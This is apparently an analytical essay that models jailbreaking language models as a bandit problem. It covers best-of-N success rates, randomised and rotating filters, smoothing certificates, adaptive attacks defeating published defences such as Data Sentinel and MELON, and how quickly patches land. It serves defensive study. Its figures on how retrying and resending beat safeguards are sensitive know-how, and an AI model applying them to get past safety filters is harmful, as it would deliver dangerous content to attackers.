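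The table compares two sets of requests, each with an average success rate of 9.1% on the first attempt. In one set, all the requests are equally hard. In the other, the success probability varies between requests, following a Beta distribution with parameters 0.4 and 4.

| Attempts per request | Still holding out, equal difficulty | Still holding out, unequal difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 91% |
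| 10 | 39% | 59% |
| 100 | 0.007% | 26% |
| 1,000 | practically none | 11% |

When requests vary in difficulty, halving the number that the model still refuses takes nearly six times as many attempts as when they are all equally difficult. The average wait across requests is infinite because a few take so long. The average success rate is therefore a poor guide to how long an attacker will wait for a particular answer.

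Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, tested this model with up to 1,000 attempts on each of 159 requests. They used three attack methods on two older language models, GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 8B. In the three cases for which they report this figure, the attacks had succeeded on 95% of requests after 223, 320 and 484 attempts per request.

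A Beta distribution fitted to the first 100 attempts predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts with an error of 1.7 percentage points on average. A simpler method, which used each request's observed success rate directly, was off by 12 points. It assumes that a request that failed in all of the first 100 attempts will never succeed, so it underestimates how often a persistent attacker succeeds.

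Comparing attack methods on a single attempt can rank them wrongly. On GPT-4.1-mini, one method did worse than another on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. After 1,000 attempts, it had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the other.

The power law does not always hold. Schaeffer and colleagues note that on Llama 3 8B every request succeeded within the attempts allowed, so there were no very hard requests to slow the average down, and failures fell faster than any power law. In *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), by contrast, many requests failed in all 100 attempts while others succeeded nearly every time, and a single Beta curve fitted badly. But 100 failures in a row are still compatible with a 3% chance of success per attempt, so some of those requests may only have needed more attempts.

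Repeating a query does not help the attacker if the model always gives the same reply to the same input, as in the experiment on 15 models. A technique with a 10% success rate then works every time on a tenth of requests and never on the rest. In the running example, if the five good techniques succeed independently of one another, together they work on 41% of requests. The other 59% will fail however many queries the attacker sends, unless the attacker rewords the request or finds a new technique.

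### Measurements in hours

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the safeguards of leading AI companies by attacking them. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that its experts found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across a range of harmful requests, for every system they tested. The jailbroken systems' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

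In one comparison of two models released six months apart, experts took about 10 minutes to get past the older model's safeguards against biological misuse, using an attack that was already public. The newer model took them more than 7 hours, and they had to develop their own attack.

The number of queries sent in these hours depends on the attacker's speed. Someone typing one query a minute sends about 10 in 10 minutes and 420 in 7 hours, while a program making ten a second sends 6,000 and 252,000. The experts may also have spent much of the 7 hours thinking of a new attack, which uses no queries. In bandit terms, they found a good technique on the existing list for the older model and had to extend the list for the newer one. The 40-fold increase in time shows that the search became harder, but not that the success rate per query fell by a factor of 40.

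In *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, calls time "a pretty rough metric". He reports that one model took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm, so a time means little without the type of request. In May 2026, The Star reported in *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* that the team had got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. That is close to the earlier 7 hours, but the two figures do not show a trend because they concern different kinds of misuse.

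In AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, an automated search found universal jailbreaks for Anthropic's classifiers, the filters around its models, with about 660,000 queries costing $330. It also found them for the input filter of OpenAI's GPT-5, with about 800,000 queries costing $210. Human red-teamers had earlier spent more than 3,700 hours on Anthropic's classifiers and produced only one fully successful attack. Random search failed even against basic filters, so adapting to the replies made a far bigger difference here than in the running example.

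The search was cheap to run but took months to develop, and AISI used accounts exempt from bans. An ordinary account would probably have been banned for so many blocked requests long before the search was over.

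## What randomising the defence achieves

A company can also randomise its safeguards instead of keeping them fixed or changing them on a timetable. It can pick a safeguard at random for each query, so that nobody knows in advance which one the query will meet. This limits how often any technique works on average. Or it can draw something once, such as the random numbers it uses in training a filter, and keep the result secret, which limits how quickly an attacker can find the weak spots.

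### A game with two filters

Suppose a company has two filters but runs only one per query, because together they would refuse too many legitimate requests. An attacker has two techniques, which get past the filters with these probabilities.

| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Technique 1 | 20% | 2% |
| Technique 2 | 2% | 20% |

If the company always runs filter A, the attacker soon notices that technique 1 works better and then succeeds on 20% of attempts. By Lai and Robbins's formula, the attacker loses only about eight successes in 1,000 queries while finding this out, and so gets about 190 harmful answers.

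If the company tosses a fair coin before every query, each technique meets each filter half the time and succeeds on 11% of attempts. The attacker then gets about 110 harmful answers, however they choose between the techniques. Their pseudo-regret is zero because neither technique is better than the other. The coin helps the company by lowering the score of the best single technique, as a timetable does, but no attacker can predict the coin tosses.

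To see why 50/50 is the best mix here, let q be the probability that the company runs filter A. Technique 1 then succeeds with probability 0.02 + 0.18q and technique 2 with probability 0.20 − 0.18q. The attacker will learn to use whichever technique succeeds more often. As q increases, the first probability rises and the second falls, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at q = 1/2.

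The attacker can toss a coin too. An attacker who uses each technique half the time succeeds on 11% of attempts against filter A and on 11% against filter B, so no way of switching between the filters can push the rate below 11%. The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, says that the two limits always meet in this way. If $a_{ij}$ is the probability that technique i gets past filter j, then

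$$\min_{q} \max_{i} \sum_j q_j a_{ij} \; = \; \max_{p} \min_{j} \sum_i p_i a_{ij},$$

where q is the defender's mix of filters and p the attacker's mix of techniques. The left side is the lowest success rate that the defender can enforce, and the right side is the highest that the attacker can secure.

An attacker can achieve nearly this much without knowing the table. Whatever filters the company runs, at least one technique will average 11% or more against them, and Exp3 does almost as well as that technique. With two techniques and 10,000 queries, Exp3 is expected to fall at most 167 successes short of the better one, so the attacker can expect at least 933 harmful answers. The company can limit the expected number to 1,100 by choosing its filter with the coin.

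The calculation assumes that the company picks the filter before it sees the message. A company that could recognise the technique would run the filter that catches it. Mixing helps only when the filters have different weaknesses. If a third technique got past both filters 15% of the time, the attacker would use that one, and no mix could bring the rate below 15%. If customers will tolerate it, running both filters is far better than mixing them. If the filters' errors are independent, each technique gets past the pair only 0.4% of the time.

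Researchers have found the same advantage for image classifiers, which attackers try to fool with small changes to a picture. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) proves that, under its model of the attacker, for any deterministic classifier some random mixture of classifiers does better in the worst case. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) gives a simple example in which an attacker can always fool either of two classifiers, but if the defender picks between them at random, every attack fails half the time.

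### Mixing and the first success

Randomising the defence mainly takes away the advantage of attackers who already know which filter is running, whether from a leak, from practice or from earlier successes. An attacker who knows that filter A is running needs 5 attempts on average for a first success, and the coin raises this to about 9. An attacker who doesn't know which filter is running does best against a fixed filter by alternating between the techniques, which takes 8.75 attempts on average, so the coin adds only about a third of an attempt.

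An attacker facing the coin-toss defence has a 99.7% chance of getting at least one harmful answer within 50 queries. No other way of choosing between these two filters would lower that figure, because an attacker who also tosses a coin has an 11% chance of getting a harmful answer on every query, whichever filter is running. Randomising therefore limits how many harmful answers an attacker can expect, but it barely hinders one who wants a single answer and can keep trying.

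The same holds for games that cover a whole conversation. *Reflections and Fragments* (2026) models jailbreak defence as a finite game in which the defender scores −1 if the attacker gets what they want and 0 otherwise. By the minimax theorem, the game has a value and each side has a best mix of strategies. But the value can lie anywhere from −1 to 0, so the defender's best mix may still lose almost every time.

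*MAGIC* (2026) raises a related problem with an earlier guarantee by Liu and colleagues for models trained in such a game. The guarantee is that the average safety score of the model's responses is at least zero. A model can meet it and still give a few harmful responses among many safe ones, and an attacker who samples often enough will find them.

### Attackers who simply retry

*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) argues that fresh randomness can even leave a defence weaker than no randomness at all. Lucas and colleagues compare a classifier that draws new random numbers for every input with a copy that draws them once and reuses them. On a single try, the two are right equally often on average. But if the first classifier handles a given input correctly with probability $p$, it does so $N$ times in a row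 with probability only $p^N$. The copy gives the same answer every time, so retrying the same input doesn't help the attacker.

In the two-filter game, if the model and both filters always react the same way to the same message, an attacker gains nothing by resending a blocked message to a fixed filter. When a coin toss picks the filter each time, resending is worthwhile, because a message that filter A stopped may get past filter B.

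The table compares four ways of choosing the filter, assuming that each technique's results against each filter are independent.

| How the company chooses the filter | Success rate of the best technique, one try | Requests that succeed after unlimited resending |
|---|---|---|
| Always filter A | 20% | 21.6% |
| New draw for every query | 11% | 38.5% |
| One draw per message, then kept | 11% | 20.8% |
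| One draw per account, then kept | 20% | 21.6% |

Fresh draws nearly halve the success rate on one try, but they also nearly double the share of requests that a patient attacker can eventually get answered. A company can avoid this increase by reusing the same draw whenever a message is resent. For example, it can calculate the choice of filter from the message text and a secret key, so that the same text always gets the same filter. This keeps the 11% cap and removes the benefit of resending the same message.

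However, an attacker can change a few words and get a new draw. Keeping one draw per account prevents that, but the attacker then faces a fixed filter and can learn to succeed 20% of the time. They can also open another account to get another draw. A company that uses randomness therefore has to decide whether it is more worried about attackers who want many answers or those who keep retrying for one.

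Lucas and colleagues also tested whether image defences owe their strength to randomness. They fixed the random numbers in three defences, then attacked the fixed and random versions with full knowledge of the model. In two of the defences, the fixed version held up about as well as the random one, although one of these had to average over at least five noisy copies of the image to do so. The third classified 67% of attacked images correctly with a single fixed noise pattern and 88% with fresh noise, but alternating between three fixed patterns matched fresh noise. Most of the protection came from averaging over noisy copies or cleaning up the image, which also work with fixed noise.

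These experiments used small images and attackers who could see inside the model. Lucas and colleagues acknowledge earlier evidence that randomness hinders attackers who can only send queries, like the jailbreak attackers considered here. But their argument about retrying does not assume that the attacker can see inside the model, so it applies directly to language models.

### A secret that the attacker has to discover

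If the defender randomises once and keeps the result secret, retrying the same message reveals nothing new, so the attacker has to explore other messages. Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, measure how many queries this takes. Their attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the task and the training method, but not the classifier's training examples or the random numbers used in training.

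The attacker first asks q yes-or-no questions about how the classifier labels inputs of their choice. They must then commit to a small change for each possible input. The attack succeeds if these changes cause at least half as many errors as an attacker with full knowledge of the classifier could cause. The query complexity is the smallest q that lets the attack succeed.

The lower bound follows from counting. The answers to q yes-or-no questions can come out in at most $2^q$ ways, so the attacker can end up with at most $2^q$ different plans. Let s be the largest share of the possible classifiers against which any single plan succeeds. All the plans together then cover at most a share $2^q s$. An attacker who wants to succeed with probability $1 - \kappa$ therefore needs

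$$q \ge \log_2 \frac{1-\kappa}{s}.$$

The share s is small when the decision boundary, the line between what the classifier accepts and what it rejects, is hard to predict. But because the bound is logarithmic, guaranteeing many queries requires an extremely small s. If no plan works against more than one in a million of the possible filters, the bound guarantees only 20 queries against an attacker who wants to succeed 99% of the time. A guarantee of 1,000 queries requires s to be about $2^{-1000}$, which is far smaller than one secret choice among a few thousand filters can achieve.

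A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training example, can reach such numbers. Głuch and Urbanke place two classes on parallel lines and pick 2m training examples at random along them. The classifier's boundary zigzags between the lines, and the shape of each stretch depends only on the few examples nearby. Learning about one stretch doesn't help the attacker with the next, so they need a number of queries proportional to m. (In this theorem, the attacker must match a fixed share of the informed attack. That share depends on the distance between the lines and isn't necessarily half.) If the defender fits a straight boundary to the same data, the attacker can find two points on it by binary search and work out the whole line, however large m is.

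Głuch and Urbanke also describe a universal defence, which adds unpredictability to any existing classifier by smoothing it and dividing up the space of inputs at random. The defence at most doubles the error rate on ordinary inputs. It forces the attacker to use at least on the order of

$$\frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{d}\,\epsilon'}$$

queries, where ε is the distance between the two classes, ε′ is the largest change that the attacker may make, and d is the number of values that describe an input. For a small colour image with 3,072 values, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 55. Leaving constants aside, a guarantee of 100 queries would cover only changes smaller than about 1/5,500 of the distance between the classes.

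All these bounds apply to an attacker who must match a large part of what a fully informed attacker could do. They do not limit how soon an attacker finds one failure. A filter with thousands of unrelated weak spots takes a long time to map, but an attacker may find one of them on the tenth query. Głuch and Urbanke mention the number of queries needed to attack one given input as a separate question that their definition does not cover.

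### How long a secret lasts

Every answer that depends on a secret can reveal a little about it. Computer scientists have studied this leakage closely for linear sketches. A linear sketch condenses a long list of n numbers into r weighted sums, using random weights that stay secret. It estimates a property of the list, such as its length as a vector, from the sums alone. If the questions do not depend on earlier answers, the number of them that a small sketch can answer grows exponentially with r.

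Hardt and Woodruff (2012), in *How Robust are Linear Sketches to Adaptive Inputs?*, proved that an attacker who chooses each list based on earlier answers can break any such sketch, unless r is almost as large as n. The attacker sends random lists and collects the ones the sketch classifies as long. These lists lean slightly towards the directions that the secret weights measure. The attacker can combine many of them to reconstruct nearly all of those directions, and the few that remain give the sketch too little information to avoid frequent errors.

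The attack needs a number of queries polynomial in r, and adding new randomness to each answer does not prevent it. *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* (2026) notes that, in this theorem, the attacker can send the queries in at most r batches and so needs to adapt only between batches.

A defender can hold out longer by keeping several secrets. A defender who has n independent sketches and uses each for only one answer can safely give n answers. Ben-Eliezer and colleagues repeated the old answer for as long as it stayed accurate, so that n sketches could support n changes of answer. *Adversarially Robust Streaming Algorithms via Differential Privacy* (Hassidim, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) raised the number of changes that n sketches could support to about n².

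The method puts every question to all n copies and, when the old answer is no longer good enough, reports the median of their answers with noise added. The noise provides differential privacy, a guarantee, first developed for personal data, that no single record has much effect on the output. Here, each copy's secret is a record. Total leakage over many noisy answers grows only with the square root of their number, so noise proportional to √λ is enough to protect the secrets over λ changes of answer. The median of n answers can tolerate noise up to about size n, so λ can reach about n². Ignoring logarithmic factors, 100 copies can handle on the order of 10,000 changes instead of 100.

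For sketches that estimate length, this is close to the limit. *No Escape from the Quadratic Barrier* (Cohen and Stemmer, 2026) gives an attack that needs roughly k² queries against a sketch with k sums at constant accuracy, again apart from logarithmic factors. By the end, the attacker can make nearly half the answers in a run of queries wrong. The attack works even if the defender knows the whole attack and changes its answering rule after every query, as long as the secret weights stay the same. *Breaking the Quadratic Barrier* (2025) reports that attacks of the same size exist for sketches that count distinct items.

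### What does not carry over to language models

A company could copy Hassidim and colleagues' design by training 100 filters separately and reporting a noisy majority vote, but it could not count on 10,000 changes of answer. The theorem assumes that each copy is accurate at least nine times out of ten on any list of questions fixed in advance, and that the copies' errors are independent. Filters trained on similar data tend to share blind spots. A technique that gets past most of them will also get past the majority vote, and the attacker doesn't need to learn any secret to use it. In Shukla and colleagues' experiment, techniques learned on one open-weight model often worked on another, which suggests that shared blind spots are common.

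The theorems that favour the attacker do not transfer to language models either. They require that the answer is calculated from weighted sums and that the attacker can send any list of numbers, but a language model is not linear and its users send text. Głuch and Urbanke's bounds are limited in a similar way, because they cover only small changes to an input, measured as a distance. A jailbreak technique may rewrite the entire request, and there is no agreed way to measure the distance between a harmful request and a harmless one.

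For language models too, a fixed secret plausibly protects less the more it is used, and noise in the answers plausibly slows this loss without stopping it. The closest measurement comes from AISI's automated search, which took about 660,000 queries to find universal jailbreaks for Anthropic's filters without access to their internals. That figure applies to one search method and one set of filters, and nobody has derived it from a theoretical bound.

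### Certificates for smoothed prompts

One kind of randomised defence for language models comes with a mathematical guarantee. *SmoothLLM* (2023) adapts randomised smoothing, a defence for image classifiers, to text. It makes N copies of each incoming message, changes some characters in each copy at random, runs the model on all of them and goes with the majority result.

Let α be the probability that one altered copy does not produce a harmful answer. The defence succeeds if at least half the copies are harmless, so the probability of success, as *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) sets it out, is

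$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2 \rceil}^{N} \binom{N}{t} \alpha^t (1-\alpha)^{N-t}.$$

Voting magnifies whatever a single copy tends to do.

| α | 1 copy | 10 copies | 100 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 99.4% | nearly 100% |
| 40% | 40% | 37% | 3% |

Everything depends on α being above one half. Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, state the requirement for any defence of this type. To fail with probability at most ε, it is enough that

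$$\alpha \ge \frac{1}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\epsilon)}{2N}}.$$

For a 95% success rate, this condition requires an α of 89% with 10 copies or 62% with 100. It is stricter than necessary, because the exact formula gives 95% with 10 copies once α reaches about 70%. Neither formula shows whether a new jailbreak technique meets the condition.

The original certificate derives α by assuming that the attacker has added a string of characters to a forbidden request, and that the jailbreak always fails once k or more of these characters change. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, found that the second assumption rarely holds. On two older models with 7 billion parameters, the success rate fell roughly exponentially as more characters changed, but levelled off above zero, at about 1% in one fit and 4% in another.

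They replaced the assumption with a weaker one, that at most a fraction ε of jailbreaks survive k or more changes. In their worked example, a company wants to stop 95% of attacks on Llama 2 and accepts an ε of 5%. The measured curve drops below 5% at six changed characters. The message has 240 characters, 100 of them added by the attacker, and the defence changes 24 at random. At least six of those changes land in the added string about 98% of the time, so α is at least about 93%. Ten copies are more than enough to reach the 95% target.

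This certificate covers only jailbreaks that behave like the ones Kumarappan and Mehrotra measured, and it assumes that the attacker neither sees the random changes nor adapts to them. It also applies only to a single query. If a message gets through 5% of the time and the defence draws new changes for every query, an attacker who resends it has a better than even chance of success within 14 tries.

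In many jailbreaks, the whole text carries the attack rather than an added string. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested 100 jailbreak prompts, chosen without regard to the defences, on six open-weight models. On average, 13.3% of attempts succeeded without a defence and 15.2% succeeded with SmoothLLM. Changing a few characters leaves the meaning intact, so the certificate does not apply and the vote mostly reproduces what the model would have done without the defence.

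Two other defences that vote over randomly altered copies did little better. One rewrites each copy without changing its meaning, and an average of 16.0% of attempts succeeded against it. The other blanks out random words and has the model fill them in, which lowered the average to 10.7%. With this second defence, the success rate fell from 56% to 28% on one model but rose from 24% to 36% on another. Four of the six models had refused every prompt without any defence, so the averages mostly reflect the other two.

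### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) is the most extensive test of published defences. It evaluates 12 defences using attacks that adapt to each one, and these attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The original evaluations, which usually used a fixed set of known attacks, had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences.

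| Type of defence | Defences | Relies on a secret? | Result of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added instructions | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | No | Over 95% on each |
| Training on attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | No | 96% to 100% |
| Filter models | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | No | Over 90% on three, 71% on PIGuard |
| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel, MELON | Yes | Data Sentinel bypassed in every case; MELON 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the design |

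Nasr and colleagues do not describe any of the 12 defences as drawing a new safeguard for each query, so the test does not show how well fresh randomness works. It also does not match the situation of a query-limited attacker, because the attackers had large computing budgets and, against the filter models, could see the filter's confidence score. Nasr and colleagues tested only two of the defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, against jailbreaks. They tested the other ten mostly against prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as an email.

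The two defences that rely on a secret are more informative. Data Sentinel gives a model a secret key to repeat and treats incoming text as dangerous if it stops the model from repeating the key. MELON runs the system a second time with a hidden replacement for the user's request, and raises an alarm if the system takes the same actions in both runs. The attackers did not have to guess the secret in either case. Against Data Sentinel, they found text that redirected the model's real task but still let it repeat the key. Against MELON, they succeeded 76% of the time without knowing that the defence was there.

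Głuch and Urbanke's bound helps explain why these secrets gave so little protection. The bound depends on s, the largest share of possible secrets against which a single plan works, so a secret slows an attacker down only if it changes which attacks work. A long random key has an enormous number of possible values, but if the same text gets past the test whatever the key is, s is close to one and the number of queries an attacker is guaranteed to need is zero.

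## What changing the defence over time achieves

When attackers have learned a safeguard's weaknesses, a company can retrain the filter, block the technique that gets through or release a new model. Each change may make the attackers' knowledge outdated and force them to explore again. How much this hinders them depends on how long a working technique lasts compared with how long it takes to find one.

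### Comparing the attacker with a moving target

If the defence keeps changing, no single technique may do well for long. The better measure is then dynamic regret, which compares the attacker with the best technique at each moment:

$$D_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \max_i \mu_{i,t} \; - \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mu_{I_t,t}\right],$$

where $\mu_{i,t}$ is the success rate of technique i on query t.

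No attacker can keep up with arbitrary changes in the defence, so theorems on dynamic regret assume a limit on how much it changes. There are two standard ways to measure the amount of change.

One way is to count S, the number of times the best technique switches. Auer and colleagues gave a version of Exp3, called Exp3.S, whose regret is of order $\sqrt{SKT}$, apart from logarithmic factors, if the attacker knows S. Plain Exp3 can push a technique's probability so low that the probability takes a very long time to recover when a change in the defence makes the technique useful. Exp3.S mixes in a little purely random choice after each update, so no technique ever drops out completely.

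The other measure takes the size of the changes into account. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, add up the largest change in any technique's success rate from each query to the next:

$$V = \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \max_i |\mu_{i,t+1} - \mu_{i,t}|.$$

The best achievable dynamic regret is provably of order $(KV)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, up to a factor logarithmic in K. An attacker can reach this rate by running Exp3 and restarting it at regular intervals. The intervals must be long enough that the attacker doesn't discard useful results, but short enough that it doesn't rely on results from a defence that has since changed.

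Suppose that in the running example a different five of the 100 techniques work in each block of 10,000 queries. Over a million queries there are 99 changes, so S is 99. Each change moves some success rates by 10 percentage points, so V is 9.9. Both formulas give about 100,000 missed successes, which is as many as the best techniques would have produced in total.

But an attacker who noticed each change immediately would do far better than that. After each change, they would need about 191 queries to find a working technique and could use it for the remaining 9,800 or so, for a total of about 98,000 harmful answers. The formulas are so pessimistic because they cover the worst case, where ordinary techniques also succeed about half the time.

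### How often the best technique has to change

A simple rule for the worst case follows from an argument by Kim and Yun (2022), in *Adversarial Bandits against Arbitrary Strategies*. If the best technique changes every L queries and the old results give no clue to the new one, each stretch of L queries is a fresh bandit problem. By Auer and colleagues' lower bound, the attacker can be made to lose at least $\frac{1}{20}\sqrt{KL}$ successes in each stretch when L is at least K. There are T/L stretches, so the loss per query is at least

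$$\frac{1}{20}\sqrt{\frac{K}{L}}.$$

For stretches shorter than K, the lower bound on the loss stays at 1/20 per query. The best technique then changes before the attacker can try them all, so shortening the stretches further adds little. Changing the defence therefore hurts the attacker most when L is no larger than about K.

The constant 1/20 is cautious. Besbes and colleagues' proof uses a defence in which one technique, redrawn at random for every stretch, succeeds with probability 1/2 + ε and all the others succeed half the time. One step of the proof shows that the loss per query is at least

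$$\varepsilon\left(1 - \frac{1}{K} - \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{-\ln(1-4\varepsilon^2)\,\frac{L}{K}}\right).$$

The table applies this formula to 100 techniques, using the value of ε up to 1/4 that is worst for the attacker. The last column gives the Exp3 bound for an attacker who knows when the changes happen and restarts the algorithm at each one.

| Queries between changes | Loss per query that no attacker can avoid in the worst case | Largest loss per query with restarted Exp3 |
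|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18 points | no guarantee |
| 1,000 | 7.6 points | 96 points |
| 10,000 | 2.4 points | 30 points |
| 100,000 | 0.8 points | 9.6 points |

The two columns differ by a factor of about twelve, so the theory shows how the loss shrinks as L grows, but the size of the loss is still quite uncertain.

With 100 techniques, the company would have to change which one works best about every 100 attacker queries. Someone typing one query a minute sends that many in an hour and 40 minutes, and a program sending ten a second takes ten seconds. But new models come out weeks or months apart. An attacker who sends 1,000 queries a day reaches 60,000 in two months, and with changes that far apart, the unavoidable loss is only about one point per query. Attackers who share their results accumulate queries even faster.

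The timing of the changes matters as well as their number, because the sum of the lower bounds is largest when all the stretches are equally long. Ten patches in one week followed by a quiet year give the attacker nearly the same opportunity as a single patch.

### When the attacker does not know how often the defence changes

A company might hope to gain something by keeping its rate of change secret. The learning rate η in Exp3.S has to suit the number of changes. Zhang (2026), in *Toward Optimal Switching Regret for Multi-Armed Bandits with Oblivious Adversary*, gives the form of the bound as

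$$\frac{(S+1)\ln T}{\eta} + \eta KT,$$

apart from constants, so more frequent changes call for a higher learning rate.

Kim and Yun gave two methods that work without knowing S. One has regret of order $S^{1/2}K^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, and the other has regret of at most order $S\sqrt{KT}$. With 100 techniques (K), a million queries (T) and 100 changes (S), the first formula gives about 464,000 missed successes, compared with 100,000 for an attacker who knows S. The second gives a million, which equals the number of queries and so guarantees nothing.

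Zhang has since removed this penalty for oblivious defences, apart from logarithmic factors. The method starts with a low learning rate and runs many small tests over stretches of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more queries. Each test checks whether some fixed technique is beating the main learner on its stretch. Once the tests have accumulated enough evidence that one is, the learner doubles its learning rate and restarts. The attacker doesn't have to estimate S or work out when the changes happened.

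So in theory a company gains little by hiding how often it changes its defence, provided the changes don't depend on the attacker. In practice the new guarantee is still far too loose to use, because it contains a factor of $(\ln T)^4$, which is about 36,000 for a million queries.

Keeping the number of changes secret does help a defence that reacts to the attacker. Marinov and Zimmert (2021), in *The Pareto Frontier of model selection for general Contextual Bandits*, consider a learner, here the attacker, whose regret is of order $C\sqrt{KT}$ when there is one change. They prove that some adaptive opponent with S changes forces this learner's regret to be of order at least $(S/C)\sqrt{KT}$, as long as S is large compared with C². If C is 1 and there are 100 changes, this is ten times the regret of an attacker who prepared for 100 changes. The attacker therefore has to choose between doing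 well against few changes and doing well against many.

### Techniques that expire

The bounds so far do not cover the case where the company patches one technique while the attacker looks for another. Chakrabarti, Kumar and colleagues (2008), in *Mortal Multi-Armed Bandits*, studied this problem for online advertisements, which disappear when a campaign ends or its budget runs out. In one version of their model, an option expires after a certain number of uses, much like a technique that the company patches after seeing it often enough. In the other, every option has a constant chance of expiring at each step, whether or not anyone uses it, which is closer to routine retraining. New options are always available in both versions.

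They give a ceiling on the average success rate per query. Let X be the success rate of a randomly chosen new technique and L its average lifetime in queries. If the attacker keeps only techniques with a success rate of at least μ, and a share q of new techniques meets that standard, the average is

$$\Gamma(\mu) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[X] + q(L-1)\,\mathbb{E}[X \mid X \ge \mu]}{1 + q(L-1)}.$$

The denominator is the expected number of queries for each new technique tried, counting one to test it and another L − 1 if it is worth keeping. The numerator is the expected number of successes from those queries. The ceiling is the value of Γ for the best choice of μ.

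The ceiling assumes that a single try reveals a technique's success rate, but a real attacker sees only whether the try succeeded. They therefore try new techniques once each until one works, then use that technique until it expires. In the running example, where 5% of new techniques succeed 10% of the time and the rest never do, finding one that works takes 200 queries on average.

| Average lifetime, in uses | Harmful answers per working technique found | Success rate over all queries | Ceiling |
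|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.9 | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| 100 | 10.9 | 3.6% | 8.4% |
| 1,000 | 101 | 8.4% | 9.8% |
| 10,000 | 1,001 | 9.8% | 10.0% |

To halve the attacker's success rate from 10% to 5%, the company has to patch each technique after about 180 uses, slightly fewer than the 200 queries it takes to find one. Patching makes little difference if a technique keeps working for much longer than it took to find. It sets the attacker back least when good techniques are plentiful. On Grok 4.5, about one random combination in 16 was a universal jailbreak, so the attacker would quickly find a replacement.

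The calculation assumes that the attacker notices immediately when a technique stops working. If the technique had a 10% success rate, the attacker needs 29 failures in a row to be about 95% sure that it has stopped working, so a silent patch wastes more of their queries than an announced one. Advance notice would help them further. *Reducing Exploration of Dying Arms in Mortal Bandits* shows a clear benefit for learners who know when options will disappear, because they can stop exploring those that are about to.

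### Techniques that wear out with use

Some jailbreak techniques lose effectiveness gradually, for example because a filter improves with each attempt. *Rotting Bandits* (Levine, Crammer and Mannor, 2017) models options whose average payoff falls or stays the same each time the learner uses them. The best strategy is then to pick whichever option currently has the highest average payoff. The learner loses nothing by leaving an option for later, because its value falls only through use.

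The attacker does not know the current payoffs, and old results can mislead them. In one simulation, option A always pays 0.5 on average, while option B pays 1 for its first 7,500 uses and 0.4 after that. A learner who averaged all past results would need another 37,500 uses of option B before its average fell to 0.5. Levine and colleagues average only the most recent results for each option, and their method won 100 comparisons with ordinary UCB in this simulation. They prove a regret bound of order $K^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, up to a logarithmic factor. *Rotting bandits are not harder than stochastic ones* (2018) later concluded that options that wear out are no harder to learn about than options with constant payoffs.

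Wear still helps the defence because it lowers the number of successes available to the attacker, even if it doesn't make learning harder. If the company patches each of the five good techniques after 100 uses and no new ones appear, the attacker can expect at most 5 × 100 × 10% = 50 harmful answers, however many queries they send. Without wear, the expected number would grow without limit as they sent more queries.

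### How fast defenders patch in practice

A patch has to block more than the exact message that prompted it. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a filter could learn to block a whole family of attacks from a few examples, using six families and three models, including GPT-4o. From one successful example per family, a language model wrote about 1,000 similar attempts, and the researchers retrained an input filter on them. The attack success rate fell by a factor of more than 240 on attacks of the same kind and more than 15 on variants the filter had not seen. The average success rate was about 1.3% with the generated examples and 12% without them.

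A fifteenfold reduction would cut a 10% success rate to 0.67%. A technique picked at random in the running example succeeds almost as often, at 0.5%, so adapting the patched technique would save the attacker little compared with starting again.

Peng and colleagues say this approach works only if the company both finds out about a jailbreak and deploys the fix quickly, and if the harm done in the meantime is tolerable. They also warn that attackers who know how the system responds may design attacks around it.

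*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, August 2026) reports data from a working product, a filter that the security company Sangfor updates with a largely automated system. Two of the researchers work at Sangfor. The system takes 16 to 24 hours to adapt to a new threat, including about two hours of human work, while the earlier manual process took 40 to 90 hours. In two months it dealt with 14 of 15 new threats without people taking over. Some were new jailbreak techniques and others were kinds of harmful content that the filter had never been trained to recognise.

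Even in 16 hours, an attacker typing one query a minute can send 960, and a program sending ten a second can send 576,000. With a lifetime of 960 uses, the attacker in the worked example still succeeds on about 8.4% of all queries. Patching within 180 uses would require a fix within three hours against the typist and within 18 seconds against the program.

The system also needs at least 30 examples of a new threat. If they all came from successful attacks, 30 harmful answers would already have got out. But Sangfor also collects examples from its own red-teaming, research papers and security forums, so it can patch some techniques before a particular attacker tries them. A technique that many people use is likely to reach the company early, so it may no longer work for an attacker who picks it up late.

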